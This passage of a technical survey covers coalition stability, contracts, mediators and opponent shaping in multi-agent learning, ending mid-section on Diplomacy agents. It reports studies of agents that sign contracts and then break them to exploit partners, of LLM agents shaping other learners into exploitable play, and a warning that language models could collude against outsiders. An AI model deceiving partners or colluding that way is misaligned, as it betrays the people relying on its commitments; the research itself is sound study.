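$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{S}\ \max_{\hat a_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[u_i(\hat a_S,a_{-S})-u_i(a)\big]$$

The bracket contains player $i$'s gain in reward $u_i$ when group $S$ switches to the actions $\hat a_S$ and everyone else follows the plan. The formula averages this gain over the group, takes the largest average over all groups and switches, and minimizes it over plans. A plan that achieves this minimum always exists.

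In Liu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two loyal partners earn 0.6 each and two traitors earn 0.2 each. A lone traitor earns 1 and leaves the partner with 0. The solution is to pick at random which player will betray the other, which gives each an average of 0.5. A player who always betrayed would average 0.6, and so would each of two players who agreed to stay loyal, so neither an individual nor the pair can gain more than 0.1 per member by deviating. In the Nash equilibrium, where both betray, neither player gains by switching alone, but the pair would gain 0.4 each by switching together. The random plan therefore gives individuals a small incentive to deviate but cuts the pair's incentive from 0.4 to 0.1 each.

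For the three defenders, "exactly two pay" reduces the largest gain to zero. In the majority vote, no plan reduces it below a quarter of a point. The payoffs add up to zero, so under any plan some pair averages zero or less, and any pair can earn a quarter of a point each by coordinating against the remaining player.

Under this average, a departure can count as tempting even if one member loses by it, because Liu and colleagues assume that the winners can compensate that member. If every member had to gain without compensation, the corresponding problem would be NP-hard to approximate closely, even in games with few joint actions.

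Linear programming solves the averaged version in small games. In large games, even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, including when only single players can leave. Liu and colleagues' algorithm treats the problem as a contest in which one side proposes a plan and the other looks for the group that would gain most by breaking it. Its running time grows exponentially only with the game's treewidth, a measure of how interconnected the players' payoffs are. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this growth. The method therefore suits games in which each player affects only a few neighbours, but games in which every player affects all the others are much harder.

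In Liu and colleagues' experiments on random games, standard learning algorithms run independently reached outcomes where groups could easily gain by deviating together. When groups were limited to two members, they could gain more in larger games.

### Defenders who face the same attacker

In *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, Mutzari, Gan and Kraus study coalitions of defenders who face a common attacker. Each defender has a number of guards to place on a shared set of targets. The attacker learns how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards will be on the day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. All the defenders want the attack to fail, but they disagree about which targets matter most.

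If defender $i$ guards target $t$ with probability $x_{it}$ and the defenders act separately, the chance that at least one guard is there is:

$$c_t = 1-\prod_i (1-x_{it})$$

Suppose two defenders have one guard each, and each independently sends the guard to one of three targets at random. Each target then has a guard with probability 5/9. If the defenders pool their guards, they never send both to the same target, and the probability rises to 2/3.

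Defenders might still leave, perhaps to steer the attacker towards a target that matters less to them. They cannot pay each other to stay, and what a departing group earns depends on how the others respond. Mutzari and colleagues therefore use a version of the core in which the remaining defenders unite to take revenge. A departure succeeds only if every departing member gains no matter how the others respond.

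With this definition, a coalition of all the defenders always has a plan that makes it stable, and an algorithm can find that plan in polynomial time. Mutzari and colleagues prove this for games in which guards are scarce and say that the result extends to other cases. The algorithm calculates how much protection each target should get so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one protected target to another. The defenders then assign their guards in turn. Each starts with the target where an attack would hurt it most, raises that target's protection to the required level, and moves on to the next until its guards run out.

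If a group leaves and rearranges its guards, some target must lose some protection, and the attacker will strike such a target. The proof shows that at least one departing member had been guarding that target and gains nothing from leaving. No other coalition could make every defender better off either.

Mutzari and colleagues concede that revenge may not be a credible threat in general. For this plan, the proof assumes only that the remaining defenders leave their guards where they were after the group leaves. That is easier to believe than a punishment that also harms the defenders who impose it, although the remaining defenders might still prefer to move their guards.

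Arrangements without the full coalition are much harder to analyse. Deciding whether any of them is stable is NP-hard, even with two defenders. Checking whether one given group could profitably leave takes only polynomial time, but 20 defenders can form more than a million groups. If many defenders have identical preferences, they can be grouped into types, and only the combinations of types need checking. Three types give eight combinations, including the empty one, however many defenders there are.

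The table compares what the tests require.

| Test | Departures that count | What enforces the agreement | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | A group could secure more alone | A binding division of the reward | What each group could earn |
| Strong equilibrium | Every member of a group gains | Self-interest, but departing members keep their word to one another | Everyone's payoffs and policies |
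| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Every member gains and no subgroup would leave again | Self-interest at every stage | The same, with free discussion before play |
| Minimum average-strong equilibrium | A group gains on average | A shared signal, which some members may still gain by ignoring | Everyone's payoffs |
| Core of the security game | Every member gains despite revenge | Joint control of the guards and the threat of revenge | The values of all defenders and the attacker |

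### Learning which coalitions are stable

All of these tests require knowing the payoffs, which learning agents rarely do. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, Cohen (2026) asks when records of past coalitions are enough to learn a Nash stable structure. The motivating example is a consulting firm that has to use old results and staff evaluations to form project teams, because trial projects would cost too much.

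The aim is a Nash-stable partition, in which no agent gains by moving alone to another coalition. Unlike the core, Nash stability does not rule out gains from leaving as a group. But it does rule out gains from joining a coalition whose members would lose by the agent's arrival, which the core does not, so neither condition implies the other. In the three-defender game, "nobody pays" would pass the same single-player test.

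In Cohen's model, an agent may join several coalitions at once. Its reward is the sum of what it gets from working with each fellow member, and any two agents value each other equally. Because of this symmetry, when an agent gains 1 by moving, the agents it left and joined also gain 1 in total. Every selfish move therefore raises everyone's total reward, and since there are only finitely many arrangements, such moves must eventually end in a stable one.

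Finding the end point can still take very long, so Cohen accepts an approximate solution. If $V_i(\varphi)$ is agent $i$'s expected reward when the agents follow the policies $\varphi$, and $V_i^{*}(\varphi_{-i})$ is what its best response to the others would earn, the arrangement is stable to within $\varepsilon$ if:

$$\max_i\left[V_i^{*}(\varphi_{-i})-V_i(\varphi)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

How much data this takes depends on how detailed the records are. With the more detailed kind, which shows what each agent got from each fellow member, an algorithm can find an approximately stable arrangement from a fairly small dataset. The data must also reflect the coalitions that would form if one agent moved. For example, if a consultant's move would create a finance team of five, the records must include a team like that. Cohen proved that no weaker condition is enough, however large the dataset.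 Records of a successful alliance alone cannot show whether its members would have done better elsewhere.

The less detailed kind of data shows only each agent's total reward. A total of 0.5 from two partners could mean 0.5 and 0, or 1 and −0.5, and the agent has good reason to leave the second partner only in the latter case. Cohen's guarantee for such data needs a stricter condition. For every possible move away from some stable arrangement, the dataset must be at least as informative as a large sample collected after that move. In many cases, Cohen's algorithms need close to the theoretical minimum amount of data.

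The model has no adversary, and the payoff records are noisy but not falsified. An adversary able to falsify them could make a bad partner look valuable.

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the nucleolus during learning to assign each agent credit for a single team reward. A neural network estimates what each possible group could achieve by itself. Training then adjusts the agents' credits to reduce the largest excess, so that no group's credit falls far short of its estimated worth. The agents can split into small groups for separate subtasks and reunite afterwards.

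Li and colleagues proved that their learning rule converges under certain conditions, and that each agent's estimated value is highest in the best coalition structure. They assume without proof that the nucleolus keeps its usual properties when the game moves between states.

They tested the method on six battles in StarCraft, a strategy video game, against four established algorithms. On the hardest map, the method's agents won more than 90% of test battles. The next best algorithm won almost 80%, and the other three never exceeded 20%. Some agents learned to draw enemy fire while others attacked isolated opponents together. The advantage was smaller on a map with only two agents to divide into groups. In a separate hunting game, where at least two predators had to catch each prey together, the method learned quickly, but an older algorithm, QMIX, was better by the end of training.

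In these tests, credit was only an accounting method for dividing a shared reward, so agents could not take their credit and leave. The results are therefore evidence of better coordination, but they don't show whether agents with separate rewards would stay in the coalition.

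## Why do independent learners fail to ally, and do enforceable contracts help?

Agents with separate rewards may never form a coalition, even when each would gain from it. Hughes and colleagues trained agents in small games where two players could beat a third by working together. Agents that learned independently did not ally, but agents that could also sign enforceable contracts did.

### The dilemma inside an alliance

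The explanation starts from the social dilemma, a two-player game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Both players get $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if:

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The third gives the players a reason to defect anyway. If $T > R$, the reason is greed, because exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. If $P > S$, the reason is fear, because a player who cooperates alone does worse than if both had defected. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. A social dilemma is strict if $2R > T + S$ also holds, so that two players do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than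 by always cooperating.

An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma inside a larger zero-sum game. A game contains one if fixing the policies of all but two players leaves those two in a social dilemma with each other. In a three-player game, one player who never adapts can be enough to create it.

To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games by drawing two payoffs, $p$ and $q$, at random between 0 and 1. In each game, the players choose 0 or 1 and divide one point. If all three choose the same number, they get a third each. Otherwise, the odd player out gets $p$ if it chose 1 or $q$ if it chose 0, and the other two split the rest equally. Hughes and colleagues tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from never choosing 0 to always choosing it. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict one in 12%. Dilemmas were more common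 when the stubborn player was more predictable.

These figures are close to the exact proportions, which follow from the payoffs. A dilemma exists if $p$ and $q$ are both above a third, so that an agent that stands apart always gets more than an equal share, or both below a third, so that it always gets less. These cases cover 4/9 and 1/9 of all possible games, a total of 56%. Only the second case is a strict dilemma, so strict dilemmas make up 11% of games.

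### Two games that learners get wrong

Matching and Odd One Out are the simplest examples. In Matching, a player who differs from the other two gets nothing and the others get half a point each, so $p = q = 0$. In Odd One Out, a player who differs takes the whole point, so $p = q = 1$. The main text of Hughes and colleagues' paper gives other values for the two games, but only these fit the games' rules and the paper's payoff table.

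Suppose that player C always chooses 0. Players A and B then face these payoffs:

| Game | How A and B cooperate | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Type of dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Both choose 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Fear, strict |
| Odd One Out | Both choose 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Greed, not strict |

Matching is the majority vote game with smaller stakes and a third of a point added to every payoff. When C chooses 0, A and B get half a point each if they both choose 1. If they both choose 0, all three players get a third of a point each. If only A chooses 1, A gets nothing, and B and C get half a point each.

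Let $b$ be the probability that B chooses 1. A then averages $b/2$ by choosing 1 and $b/2 + (1-b)/3$ by choosing 0. Choosing 0 is better by

$$\frac{1-b}{3}$$

which is positive unless B is certain to choose 1. Each time A learns from its rewards, it therefore becomes a little more likely to choose 0. The same is true of B, and as B drifts towards 0, A's reason to do so gets stronger. In Hughes and colleagues' calculations, the learners ended up earning a third each from every starting point except the perfect alliance itself. That alliance is a Nash equilibrium, since neither member would gain by switching to 0 alone, but the slightest doubt about the partner is enough to undo it.

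In Odd One Out, A and B do best to match C some of the time. If each independently chooses 0 with probability $m$, their joint reward averages:

$$\frac{2}{3}m^2 + 2m(1-m)$$

The first term covers rounds in which A and B both choose 0. All three players then match, so A and B get two thirds of a point between them. The second term covers rounds in which exactly one of A and B chooses 1 and gets the whole point. The sum is largest at $m = 3/4$, where A and B together get 3/4 of a point, or 3/8 each.

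Learners do not stay there. If B chooses 0 with probability $m$, A averages $m$ by choosing 1 but only $m/3$ by choosing 0. Both learners therefore tend towards always choosing 1, which makes C the odd one out in every round and gives A and B nothing. Neither then has an incentive to change, because each gets zero whatever it does while the other keeps choosing 1. Hughes and colleagues also found that small differences in the agents' starting points or learning rates made their behaviour develop very differently.

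A shared signal that assigned 1 to one of the two learners and 0 to the other would let them win the whole point between them every round, for an average of half a point each. Neither could gain by disobeying it. The failure in Odd One Out is therefore partly a coordination failure, although greed drives the learners away from matching C.

### Giving away chips

Gifting is a longer, turn-based game for three players, who each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, the players have used all their own chips and hold only those they were given. The player with the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for the most share it.

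If everyone always discards, all three players finish with no chips and get a third of a point each. This is a Nash equilibrium, because giving a chip away can only help a rival. But if A and B each give the other one chip and discard the rest while C discards everything, A and B tie for first and get half a point each.

One of them has to give first. If A gives B a chip and B then discards its own chips, B wins the whole point and A gets nothing. For a single exchange, $R$ is 1/2, $T$ is 1, $S$ is 0 and $P$ is 1/3, so the players have reason to be greedy and afraid.

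Hughes and colleagues trained three independent agents on this game with an actor-critic method, from ten random starting points. The agents remembered earlier turns, so they could in principle have rewarded generosity. Instead, they quickly learned to discard every chip, and each game ended in a three-way draw.

A bot then replaced one learner and copied another, player 0. If player 0 gave the bot a chip, the bot gave one back. Player 0 learned to give the bot chips, and the two shared the point. The third player first learned to discard its chips, but its choices soon stopped affecting its reward and became random.

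So the learning method could discover that giving is worthwhile when a partner reciprocates, but it could not produce such a partner. Because an untrained agent gives and discards more or less at random, a gift to it brings no reliable return. Both agents therefore stop giving before either can learn to reciprocate.

### A channel for contracts

Hughes and colleagues next gave agents a way to make binding agreements. At each step of the game:

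1. Each player offers one contract or none. An offer names a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action that the player promises to take itself.
2. If two players offer each other the same contract, it becomes binding.
3. The game then blocks every action except the promised ones.
4. On the next step, all the agents see which contracts the players offered.

Each agent's neural network has one output for moves in the game and another for contracts. Both learn only from the game's reward, so agents get no bonus for signing a contract.

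When two of the three learners could sign contracts, they consistently tied for first place and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. They discarded fewer chips as they signed more contracts. In 50 test games, players who signed more gifting contracts tended to finish with more chips.

Blocking an agent's other actions is a drastic form of enforcement, so Hughes and colleagues also tried punishment. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to fulfil it and lost one point if it failed. This penalty was enough to deter an agent from cheating to turn a two-way draw into an outright win, which would gain it only half a point. Once an agent had kept or broken a contract, it could sign another.

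Punishment made contracts harder to learn. An untrained agent acts at random, so it often breaks its contracts and loses points. It can avoid the penalty by keeping its contracts or by signing none, and signing none is much easier to learn. The agents would therefore stop signing contracts before they were skilled enough to keep them.

Hughes and colleagues solved this problem by making agents sign contracts at random during training, which they call a trembling hand. The system repeatedly chose a random contract between two players who had none and made each offer it with a probability of at least 50%. As the agents improved at the game, they learned that they could keep contracts and avoid the penalty. Hughes and colleagues measured performance in separate games without this interference.

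The agents first learned to discard their chips and even signed contracts promising to do so. Later they learned that contracts to exchange gifts were useful and began to form two-player alliances. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because some players still broke their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

### Who enforces the contract, and who is left out?

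In both versions, the game itself enforces the contract, without error and with full information about what each player promised and did. The agents learn to use the contract system but do not create it. Hughes and colleagues leave open how such a system could emerge among learning agents without an outside enforcer.

The contracts Hughes and colleagues study also cover only two players and one action each. Larger alliances would be harder to arrange, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of players. In a game with many states, contracts on single moves would be too fine-grained. The researchers suggest that allies could hand their decisions to a central agent or sign contracts about broader outcomes.

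A larger problem is that an enforceable alliance of two still excludes the third player. The prize in Gifting is always one point, so A and B together gain the third of a point that C loses. When all three agents can sign contracts, they gain nothing as a group, and equally skilled players still average a third of a point, as they did when everyone discarded. Hughes and colleagues compare the increased flow of chips to a rise in gross domestic product, though they warn that the model is a toy. But chips in this game are valuable only to a player who has more of them than the others.

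Contracts therefore make alliances possible but do not determine which alliance should form. This is the empty-core problem again. A contract also protects an alliance only while the contract is in force.

### Payments instead of promised actions

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out another weakness of contracts that fix actions in *Get It in Writing*. A selfish agent will sign one only if it gains from the actions themselves. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only near a clean river, agents earn rewards for eating apples but not for removing waste, so no agent would sign a contract to clean while another ate.

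In their version, a contract moves reward from one agent to another. One agent proposes it, and any agent can veto it. After signing, the agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward for each one. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might each get −1 and two defectors −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. If the contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player, a lone defector and its victim both end up with −1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

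Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if a single agent proposes the contract and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium without empty threats, since no agent would gain by changing its own policy in any situation that could arise. The theorem requires agents to observe the full state of the game.

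The proposer can keep all the benefit of a contract by offering the others just enough to match what they would get without one, which leaves them no reason to refuse. Letting several agents make proposals can destroy the guarantee, though it might seem fairer. An agent may then waste effort improving its position before another agent makes an offer, so that the offer has to be more generous.

The theorem is useful against an enemy only if the enemy is not a party to the contract. In Gifting, the three players' rewards always total one point, so every outcome is already the best for the group. But when the opponent's policy is fixed, the other two players are in an ordinary two-player game, to which the theorem can apply. In Odd One Out, A and B together win the most when one chooses 1 and the other chooses 0, but the winner takes the whole point. A contract that transfers half a point from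 the winner to the partner gives both an equal share in every round.

In experiments with two, four and eight agents, standard learning algorithms handled such contracts well in simple games but poorly in larger versions of Cleanup. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. In the first, which takes up nine tenths of training, the system imposes random contracts and the agents learn to play under each one, because, as with the trembling hand, they have to experience contracts before they can judge them. In the second, they stop changing how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

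In Cleanup and two other complex games, agents trained this way almost always earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to direct all the agents. The exception was a two-agent version of Harvest, another apple-eating game, in which the agents had enough space to avoid each other and did best without contracts.

The designers had chosen the form of each contract in advance, so the agents had to learn only one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste. This matters because when Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, 2025) ran the same algorithm on a Prisoner's Dilemma without a specially designed set of contracts, the agents failed to find a contract both would accept and ended up defecting.

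### Mediators and voluntary commitments

Agents can also cooperate by letting a trusted third party, or mediator, act for them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent decides whether to commit to the mediator or act for itself. The mediator then chooses actions for the agents that commit, and can follow a different policy for each possible coalition.

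In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both commit, but defect for a player who commits alone. Committing is then never worse than defecting independently, and it is better if the other player commits too. The players have to trust the mediator but not each other.

A mediator trained only to maximize the coalition's total reward sometimes drove agents away. Some could do better alone, and others stayed out to exploit those that had joined. Ivanov and colleagues added training constraints that gave agents a reason to commit. They also found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power to produce good outcomes.

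A mediator can remove the need for separate contracts between every pair of agents, but the constraints protect only against single agents leaving, not against several leaving together. Ivanov and colleagues left group departures to future work because there are so many possible groups.

In Zhu and colleagues' method, which uses no mediator, each agent announces what it plans to do next, sees everyone else's plans and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the game enforces their plans. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely. An agent can therefore judge a proposal after seeing it, whereas under Hughes and colleagues' rules two agents had to choose the same contract at the same time.

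The learning method also accounts for how an agent's proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. An extra training term discourages proposals that would leave anyone worse off. In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund, groups of two, three, five and ten agents agreed to the joint plan more than 99% of the time. Agents trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma refused to commit if their partner proposed to defect, and defected themselves.

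Some useful agreements have to cover more than one step. Zhu and colleagues built a game in which, under the best joint plan, one player loses a point and the other gains two. No player would accept that loss in a one-step agreement. When agents could commit to several steps at a time, they learned to take turns losing the point, and each gained an average of half a point per step.

Unanimous consent is a good rule when everyone in the group can gain, but it would prevent an alliance against one of the voters. In the majority vote, C would veto any plan by A and B to beat it. The members would have to decide who belonged to the coalition before they could use the method.

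*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with several alternatives in four social dilemmas. The players were six language models from 2024 and 2025, each instructed to maximize its own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 without any help. Payment contracts raised the average to 80, and mediators raised it to 70. Playing repeatedly with the same partner, which requires no enforcer, raised it to 59. Letting players see a new partner's past behaviour raised it to 32 at most.

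The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' instructions themselves and then voted on them, so one good proposal was often enough for everyone. All the mechanisms could in theory have supported full cooperation, so the differences in their results show how much depends on whether agents can find and use the right strategy. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same tools could help agents collude at the expense of outsiders, which is the purpose of an alliance against a common enemy.

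### Learning to choose partners

Even with contracts, agents have to decide whom to join and how to divide the gains. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) studies this with groups of five agents. Each agent has a weight, and a team wins a fixed reward if its members' weights total at least 15. Only one team can win, and agents outside it get nothing.

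In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If everyone on the team accepts, the game ends and each member receives its share. If anyone refuses, the game either ends with no reward for anybody or continues with another random proposer. An agent that holds out for more may therefore be left with nothing, and this risk stops the endless exchange of better offers that an empty core would otherwise allow.

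An agent's bargaining power depends on how many winning teams it can complete, which may have little to do with its weight. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament and a government needs 50, any two of them can form one, so the smallest is as powerful as the others. The Shapley value, a standard measure of this power, is based on every order in which the agents could join a team one at a time. In a game with a single prize, an agent's value is the fraction of these orders in which its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. Each of the three parties has a value of one third.

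Bachrach and colleagues trained agents independently for 500,000 games and tested them with new sets of weights. On average, the agents' shares of the reward were close to their Shapley values, although nobody had programmed them to seek a fair division. The main exceptions were games with very unequal bargaining power, in which the strongest agents got less than their Shapley values and the weakest got more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley values did not remove the difference.

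The trained agents also earned more than simple bots. In groups of five learners, an agent earned about 20% of the reward on average. A bot that took one learner's place earned 17.8% if it bargained according to weight and 18.5% if it used Shapley values. Bachrach and colleagues note that a more carefully designed bot might do better than their agents.

In another version, agents moved around a grid and formed teams by standing in the same area and stating how much reward they wanted. The agent with the highest weight earned much less if it started far away, because the others had time to form a team before it arrived. Theories based only on which teams could win do not account for the advantage of starting closer.

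Independent learners could form teams here, unlike in Gifting, because accepting an offer immediately produced the agreed reward. No one had to give first or could take a partner's contribution and give nothing in return. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to choose allies and bargain with them when agreements are enforced automatically, but they do not test whether agents stay loyal when they could defect.

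### Alliances without an enforcer

An alliance needs no enforcement if helping an ally also benefits the donor. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) studies games in which two players each divide a budget over their own set of contests against the same opponent. It shows that in some of these games, both players gain if one gives part of its budget to the other. The donor can gain because the opponent may shift resources toward the strengthened ally, leaving the donor under less pressure. In almost all the games, a transfer can raise the players' total reward, but the donor may end up with less.

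*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) considers players who know the enemy's budget, or each other's, only to within a certain factor. However large that factor is, in some games a transfer is sure to help both players. These are results about what players could gain, and neither paper involves learning agents.

Where a gift does leave the giver worse off, an agent might instead try to teach its partner to return it. This is called opponent shaping: an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the others will learn. Unlike an independent learner, a shaping agent expects its partner to adapt and tries to influence how.

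In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Before updating its policy, a LOLA agent calculates how the update will change the opponent's next step of learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They behaved much like the copying bot that made gifts worthwhile in Gifting, but they learned the behaviour themselves.

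However, LOLA is hard to use in an alliance. According to Ivanov and colleagues, it works only for two players and assumes the opponent uses a particular kind of learning method. It also needs access to the opponent's internal parameters, or an estimate of them from behaviour. Later methods let the shaping agent learn from experience instead. The agent plays many games against a partner that updates its policy after each one, and adjusts its own policy only after the whole series.

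Shaping can be used to exploit other learners as well as to cooperate with them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied it to small language models that learned while playing repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, but when one of them was replaced by a shaper, the shaper led the other into a pattern of play that the shaper could exploit. In games where the players' interests were closer, shaping helped both to coordinate. An agent that learns readily from its allies can therefore also be manipulated by them.

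Two agents that can both exploit a learner may push each other towards cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), without a special shaping method. Their agents played half their games against each other and half against simple opponents that followed randomly chosen rules for responding to the previous move. An agent did not know which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work it out during the game and adapt.

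Weis and colleagues then traced how cooperation developed. Agents trained against the simple opponents learned to adapt quickly to whoever they met. This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, in which a player rewards its partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share. When two extortionists met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated. Agents that trained only with each other, or that knew in advance whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

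The varied opponents seem to have given the agents a chance to meet players who already respond to kindness or betrayal, which the agents in Gifting lacked. But these experiments involved two players and no enemy, so it remains unknown whether the same pressure would hold an alliance together while a third player tried to break it up.

A newer shaping method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more than two agents. It adjusts the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the adjusted advantage for agent $i$ as:

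$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)A^j_t$$

Here $A^i_t$ is the agent's own advantage at step $t$, $A^j_t$ is another agent's, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum measures how well things have gone for agent $i$ so far. If they have gone better than expected, the agent favours actions that also benefit the others, and if worse, it favours actions that harm them.

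This is a form of reciprocity, but it treats all the other agents alike. In a zero-sum game, all the players' advantages sum to zero, so the others' advantages sum to $-A^i_t$. The formula then reduces to a multiple of the agent's own advantage and gives it no reason to prefer one player to another. To support an alliance, the sum would have to include the allies and leave out the enemy, which requires the agent to know who they are.

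## What happens when allies can break their promises?

An enforced contract removes the temptation to betray a partner, but many alliances have no enforcer. Researchers have studied such alliances in Diplomacy, a 1959 board game in which seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of the game Diplomacy. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power and tries to capture supply centres. A player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map wins. On each turn, the players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's.

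Allies are valuable in Diplomacy because they can support each other's moves. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris. They are equally strong, so neither succeeds. If a unit in Picardy supports the red one, red takes Paris. The seven powers start out roughly equal, so a player needs this kind of help from others to get ahead.

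The same rules make betrayal profitable later. A player who trusts a neighbour can leave their shared border undefended and fight elsewhere. Because orders are simultaneous, the player discovers a broken promise only when the neighbour's units arrive. Two allies cannot both win, since they would need 36 centres between them. But they can share a draw, and when one player pulls ahead, the others often unite to force a draw. In Paquette and colleagues' collection of more than 150,000 human games, about 40% ended with a single winner and 60% in a draw.

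### How the agents make deals

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of broken promises between learning agents in Diplomacy. Kramár and colleagues took agents that other researchers had trained to play without messages and added the ability to negotiate, without training their neural networks any further. Each agent has one network that suggests plausible orders and another that estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. Before moving, the agent samples many possible sets of orders, simulates how the other players might move, and picks the set that gives it the best average chance of winning.

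They tested two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only deal available is peace for the next turn. Neither side may attack the other's units, enter or hold its supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The deal takes effect if both players propose it. An agent proposes peace if its simulations show it would be more likely to win with the deal than without it.

Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies the next order for every unit of both agents. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the others. It then picks one of the contracts it proposed or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. Agents therefore compete for partners, and an agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a rival.

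To find contracts that both sides might accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' chances of winning under a contract, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without one, the solution is the contract with the largest product of gains:

$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0)$$

Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 16% and 11% gives gains of 6 and 1 percentage points, whose product is 6. One that raises both to 13% gives a product of 3 × 3 = 9, so the agents prefer it, although the total gain is smaller.

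A player without this deal might still make one with somebody else, so the agents also simulate the rest of the negotiations. They repeatedly work out which deals the other pairs would probably make and adjust each player's fallback accordingly. The agents consider only a sample of the possible contracts. There are far too many to check them all, because a player can have between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders on a single turn.

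Kramár and colleagues first made all contracts binding. They mixed negotiating and silent agents in every proportion and ran 10,000 games for each mixture. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators available as partners.

### Agents that sign and then deviate

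Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator negotiates like the others but chooses its orders as if it had no contracts. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than honest negotiators, whose contracts still restricted them.

A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and simulates the next turn on that basis. It compares its best orders overall with its best orders under the contract, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain by doing so. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

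The contract itself creates much of this advantage, because detailed promises make exploitation easier as well as coordination. In a Propose-Choose deal, an honest partner reveals exactly what all its units will do. The deviator can choose a best response to those orders, while the partner has planned for orders that the deviator will not carry out.

### Refusing to deal and striking back

As a defence, Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that keep their own contracts but react when a partner breaks one. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to reduce the partner's chance of winning. If $V_i$ is its own chance and $V_j$ is the deviator's, it chooses the orders that maximize:

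$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the two goals equal weight. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent would choose the first, but a Sanctioning Agent chooses the second because it lowers the deviator's chance by 15 percentage points and its own by only two.

Refusing to deal greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators, but they could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when there were few Binary Negotiators. Punishment was more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Neither defence is a disadvantage among honest players, because Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents both negotiate normally until somebody cheats them.

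Only the cheated partner reacts, so the defence doesn't require a third party to judge the case or the other agents to agree on who is guilty. It works only if the victim can detect the violation. In Diplomacy, each contract lists the permitted moves and all orders become public after the turn, so an agent can check without error whether its partner complied.

### When a deviator learns to wait

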